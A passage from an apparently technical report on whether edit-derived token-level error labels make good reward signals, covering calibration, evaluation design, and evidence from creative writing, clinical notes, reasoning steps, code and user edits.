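### Are the rewards the right size?

MCC and F1 treat labels as right or wrong, but a reward model such as TLCR's outputs a number, and training uses the size of that number. The relevant property is therefore calibration. If a model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of the tokens to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance of error are wrong.

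To measure this, a developer sorts tokens into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share that annotators marked as wrong. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the differences, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (tokens in group / all tokens) × |average prediction − share wrong|.

Rarity causes trouble here too. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tokens:

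| Group | Tokens | Average prediction | Share wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably fine | 900 | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| Probably wrong | 100 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The calibration error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.8 points, which looks tolerable. But the model is 50 points too confident about the 10% of tokens in the second group, which get most of the penalties. Any report should therefore give the calibration error for heavily penalised tokens separately.

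A word-level labeller should be tested on ranking as well as calibration. In the 100-word text with 10 errors, a model that gives every word a 10 per cent chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the wrong words from the correct ones. It would fail any test of ranking, such as the area under a ROC curve.

If a model is trained and tested on edit-derived tags, good calibration means that it accurately predicts the chance of an edit, not the chance of an error. On the German part of HJQE, such a model would overstate the chance of an error nearly threefold on average. Correcting this requires some directly annotated text. A modest amount can be enough to rescale the predictions, but rescaling can't fix a ranking that places "purchase" above a real mistake.

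### Does locating the error help?

The final test is whether token-level rewards produce a better model than one reward per answer. Both models should be trained on the same edited answers, because much of the benefit in earlier experiments came from the edits and not from the token-level signal. They also need the same starting model and the same amount of training. The developer should compare the lengths of the two models' answers, since token rewards can make answers longer or shorter.

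A third version, which keeps the number of penalties in each answer but moves them to random tokens, would make the comparison more informative. If it does as well as the version with the true locations, the locations contribute nothing, however high the labeller's MCC. Kreutzer and colleagues used a similar design, with random marks and sentence-level weights, and most of the gain remained without the exact locations.

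Such a comparison needs a large test. When two models each win about half of their comparisons with a third, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is roughly 0.71/√n, where n is the number of prompts for each model. A difference of 2 percentage points is twice its standard error when n is about 5,000. Xu and colleagues found a difference of 0.4 points between token-level and whole-answer rewards, which would require about 125,000 prompts per model to meet the same standard. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce these numbers, but extra prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. To measure that variation, the developer has to train each version several times.

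The developer should also have no access to the test labels while adjusting the reward model. WMT allowed up to five submissions a day in 2026, but the public leaderboard scored them against marks from a simple baseline system. This let participants check that their files worked without letting them tune their labellers to the human annotations.

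## Do the lessons carry over from translation to other AI output?

Most of the evidence about faults in edit-derived labels comes from translation, which should be one of the easier settings for such labels. The source text determines what the output should mean. Most outputs are a sentence or a short passage, and many errors, such as "in" for "on", affect only a word or two. The editors are often trained translators, and they read the same source as the system, so the system could in principle have written whatever they add. Other kinds of AI output lack some of these advantages, although code has one that translation doesn't.

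### Fiction and other creative writing

A request for a story leaves most of the story's content open, so an editor has no source text to check the output against. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs averaged 205 words and were mostly fiction. For each edit, the writer selected a passage, rewrote or deleted it, and chose one of seven reasons. Awkward wording accounted for 28 per cent of the 8,035 edits, poor sentence structure for 20 per cent, unnecessary exposition for 18 per cent and clichés for 17 per cent. The rest dealt with purple prose, a lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses. Few of these problems would count as errors under HJQE's narrow definition.

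The writers' software recorded each edit as they made it, so no program had to work out the changes from two finished texts. This avoids ties and misplaced tags, but the writers still disagreed. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs and averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. The passages they selected overlapped by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.23 if the reason also had to match. In one paragraph, all three changed a phrase that compared some numbers to an unsolvable riddle. One shortened it, another wrote a new image and the third deleted it. There is therefore more reason to penalise the old phrase than to reward any particular replacement.

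Good edits to fiction can also add facts that nobody asked for. One prompt was for an account of the narrator and her father eating at a restaurant. The writer added that they had been going there for two years, since the narrator's mother died. The added detail makes the story better, and a model that learns to invent such details has learned something useful about fiction.

Twelve of the writers then ranked versions of the same paragraphs without knowing who had edited them. They put the writer-edited version first 65 per cent of the time. Versions edited by a language model came second on average, ahead of the unedited originals. In half the trials, the model rewrote passages it had selected itself, and in the other half it rewrote passages a writer had selected. The model's versions had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases, so having a professional identify the problem passages didn't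 lead to better paragraphs.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used an enlarged set of these edits to train reward models that score whole paragraphs. The best model was trained both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to predict the writers' quality scores. It picked the better text 74.3 per cent of the time on average across five datasets, but its accuracy was 99.8 per cent on a dataset of human and AI texts, 67.3 per cent when both texts were by people, and 51.0 per cent, about chance, on preferences from a public website. Recognising AI writing therefore accounts for much of the high average, and the experts' taste did not predict the public's preferences.

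On new paragraphs, the model agreed with professional writers 66 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, the model's median score rose by about 0.2 points out of 10 with each edit, even though it had trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. A developer could use such a model to estimate what each edit contributed without treating every changed word as an error.

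### Factual text and clinical notes

Facts should be easier to agree on than style, because a statement can be checked against something outside the text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) gives this modest support. Three professional copy-editors marked problems in news articles and short answers to questions. Their agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had a factual problem, 0.24 on tone and 0.15 on structure, using a measure designed for labels that are unevenly distributed. The differences were much smaller using kappa, which gave 0.18, 0.01 and 0.13 respectively. Factual problems were also the rarest kind, which tends to raise the first measure.

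The copy-editors often marked the same places. Between 64 and 80 per cent of one person's marks overlapped with another's, although these figures don't account for chance overlap. They agreed on whether a whole text was "slop", or low-quality AI writing, only about as often as chance would predict (kappa was close to zero).

Annotators agree more when they have a correct version to compare with. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset of sentences edited to contain false statements, two annotators per language saw each sentence before and after the edit and classified the error. Their kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. The comparison showed them where the error was, so they didn't have to find it.

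Annotators disagree more when they have to find unsupported statements unaided. Mu-SHROOM, a competition covering answers in 14 languages, records this disagreement in its labels. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the competition's two sets of labels. The "soft" set includes every passage that any annotator marked, while the "hard" set includes only those that a majority marked. Systems have to predict both, so a passage that only one annotator marked still counts.

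Doctors who edit clinical notes often have information that the model wasn't given, a problem that translation mostly avoids. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes drafted by a commercial system that listens to consultations. They estimate that more than 45 per cent of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. Suppose a blood test comes back after the consultation and the doctor adds "potassium 3.1" to the draft. The addition is correct, but the test result wasn't in the model's input, so a model trained on the edit can learn only to write plausible potassium levels.

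The real notes were private, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions in a public dataset. Three small models drafted summaries of each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the patient's clinician had written. Each small model then trained on the edited versions of its own drafts:

| Model | Match with clinicians' summaries, before | After | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1–5), before | After |
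|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

The summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the notes. A developer who measured only their similarity to the clinicians' summaries would have considered the result a clear success.

To fix this, another GPT-5.5 program sorted the edits and undid those that the notes didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept most of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained one in nine.

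The program was much worse at recognising edits that reflected personal taste. It agreed with experts in 78 per cent of cases on whether an edit to one model's drafts was supported, but in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit reflected a personal preference. The experts themselves were unanimous on 16 of those 25. Preferential edits are therefore as hard to separate from corrections here as in translation, even for a recent model.

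These models imitated whole summaries, but token-level rewards could make the problem worse. FIGA, for example, gives its full positive weight to the words an editor adds, and its editor had a reference answer that the model being trained couldn't see.

### Reasoning with one early mistake

In a chain of reasoning, one error can make every later statement wrong. Suppose a model writes: "Three pens at £4 each cost £14. With the £5 notebook, that makes £19. The change from £50 is £31." Correcting the first total to £12 changes the later numbers to £17 and £33. A comparison of the two versions would label three numbers BAD, although the model made one mistake and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

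Researchers in this field therefore usually label steps instead of words, and look for the first wrong one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProcessBench* that the correctness of steps after the first error is ambiguous, because a step can follow validly from a false premise. This resembles the finding that translation models learned better when training left out unmarked words after the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) cites earlier evidence that identifying the first error in a solution is enough to train a step-level reward model effectively.

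Even this simpler label is hard to assign. Zheng and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics check 3,400 solutions, with a correct solution for reference. Three experts checked each one, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. Among the faulty solutions in the final set, the first three experts had agreed on 67 per cent of the school-level problems but only 48 per cent of the hardest ones. These figures overstate agreement, because the researchers had discarded about 30 per cent of all the solutions, mostly because the experts did not agree.

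A solution can reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step. On the hardest problems, 52 per cent of solutions with a correct answer contained a faulty step, compared with 3.5 per cent on school-level problems.

Developers often avoid human labels by using Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared this method with human labels and with labels from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B. They tested the reward models trained on these labels in two ways. One test, ProcessBench, combines accuracy in finding the first error with accuracy in recognising error-free solutions. In the other, the reward model picks the best of eight solutions, and the score is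 the share of picks with the right final answer.

| Labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo, older dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Human labels were much better for finding errors, even with less than a third as much data. The top three rows are in the opposite order for picking a whole solution, but the differences are small, and none of the reward models beat a simple vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on only the examples where the judge and the Monte Carlo method agreed on the location of the error. These made up about 40 per cent of the data, and the model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

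*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In that paper, a model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench, while the best model had been trained with large-scale step labels.

### Code and its tests

Code can be run, so a developer can check whether an edit worked without asking another editor. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to make labels. GPT-4o wrote programs together with tests for them, and 36.7 per cent of the programs passed at first. The model then used the error messages to revise the others for up to five rounds, which raised the share that passed to 67.5 per cent. Each repaired program and one of its earlier, failing versions became a training pair, and the lines that differed between them marked the fault.

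Passing a test shows that the revision as a whole worked, but some of the lines it changed may have been correct already. Wu and colleagues therefore removed pairs where the changes affected only comments, formatting or variable names, or where more than 20 lines of the failing program had changed. They started with 104,000 examples and kept 59,302. A similar filter for translation would have to recognise harmless synonyms, which perplexity did poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

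The training method is a version of DPO. It raises the probability of every token in the working program but lowers only the tokens on changed lines in the failing one:

change in failing program = Σ over changed lines of log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and its frozen starting copy give to a token. This method raised the average of nine coding scores from 45.5 to 48.8 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder 7B and from 49.3 to 52.5 per cent for CodeQwen1.5 7B. Ordinary DPO left DeepSeek-Coder at 45.5 and lowered CodeQwen1.5 to 47.0. As with TD-DPO, part of the benefit may come from imitating the text that the two versions share.

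The check also depends on the quality of the tests. GPT-4o wrote both the programs and the tests, so if it misunderstood a task, it might revise a correct program until it passed an incorrect test. The studies of over-editing also showed that tests don't distinguish small repairs from large ones.

Developers can also use edits to train a model to find bugs, much as WMT's participants used them to train systems to find wrong words. In *Less is More* (2025), the model receives a faulty program, a test the program fails and its output on that test, and learns to predict the difference between the faulty and corrected versions. The output gives the model a direct clue to what went wrong, and a translation has no equivalent.

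### Edits by ordinary users

People who use AI to write emails or reports edit its drafts for their own purposes, so developers can collect large numbers of edits without paying anyone to make them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compares three ways to learn from a prompt *x*, the model's draft *y* and the user's version *y′*:

- imitation, which trains the model to write *y′*;
- preference learning, which trains it to favour *y′* over *y*;
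- reward learning, which predicts how much a user will edit a draft and trains the model to reduce that amount.

The theory assumes that users' edits reveal an ideal way of writing, π*. If *q* is the probability that a user turns one text into another, then

q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

If the ideal favours one text over another by four to one, users change the worse text into the better one four times as often as the reverse. A user who always replaces "purchase" with "buy" therefore has an ideal that never includes "purchase", and a model that serves only this user should learn never to use the word. A preferential edit makes the labels wrong only if the model is supposed to serve other people too.

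The theory also assumes that a user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the ideal text. It follows that the edited texts are at most (1 − γ) times as far from the ideal as the drafts were. If γ is 0.2, up to 80 per cent of the original distance can remain. A model that imitates the edits can stay that far from the ideal however much data it has. Preference learning avoids this limit because it needs only the direction of the change, but it depends on the data covering the kinds of text the trained model might write. Reward learning works best when the amount of editing follows a simple rule.

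The experiments tested imitation and preference learning but left out reward learning because it was hard to implement. They also tested two combinations. The early ensemble trains one model on both objectives at once. The late ensemble keeps several trained models and chooses among them as users edit their drafts. Each time, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edits − α√(log t / n),

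where *t* is the number of drafts so far, *n* is how many of them that model wrote and α controls how often the system tries models it has used little.

A language model played the user and was given a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "question answering style". A strong user applied the whole list in each edit, while a weak user applied only part of it. The table shows edits per word of the draft when a strong user tested the trained models.

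| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest gap from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

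Imitation did much better on summaries when the training edits came from a strong user, as the theory predicts. The late ensemble didn't come first in any of the four settings, although the paper concludes that it works best. It was never far behind, but its lead over the early ensemble on that measure (0.159 compared with 0.161) is too small to matter. For emails, preference learning alone did at least as well as either ensemble.

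The simulated users were also more helpful than real ones. They always had a preference in mind and never added a fact they had learned on a phone call. A real user in a hurry may send a flawed draft unchanged, which counts here as a perfect score. Aiming for fewer edits could also reward unsupported guesses, since a doctor has less to change when a made-up potassium level happens to be right.

### Can better editors and more data make up for this?

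One view is that the translation findings matter less now. In much of WMT's data, only one person checked each translation, and that person missed errors, while a developer today can have several strong models edit each of a million answers. Good evidence supports this view. In *Beyond Prompts*, three models combined matched an expert's error marks better than another expert did, and Lyu and colleagues got better span labels from a model's own repeated marks than from one set of human marks. Random mistakes also tend to average out as the data grows.

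The opposite view is that AI editors repeat the same faults on a larger scale. The results on reasoning support this view, since 264,000 human labels worked better than 860,000 automatic ones for finding errors. But the AI judge in that experiment was a 2024 model, and a current one might match the human labels. Better models could, however, make the Monte Carlo labels worse, because those labels counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer, and a stronger model is more likely to recover from a bad step.

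The same distinction applies to edits. A more capable editor should miss fewer errors and can follow an instruction to change little, but it can't give the model that wrote the draft a doctor's private knowledge or turn the three pen-and-notebook totals into one mistake. More data doesn't help with these faults either. In the clinical experiment, accuracy improved steadily as Jeong and colleagues removed more of the unsupported edits, but the match with clinicians' summaries hardly changed.

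Two measurements would help decide between these views for a particular kind of output. If adding more AI edits keeps making a reward model better at finding errors that experts have marked directly, the remaining mistakes are probably random enough for scale to help. If the reward model stops improving, and its false alarms change when a different model does the editing, it has learned the editor's habits. Picking the best of several answers is a poor substitute for either test, because it ranked the Monte Carlo labels first in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.
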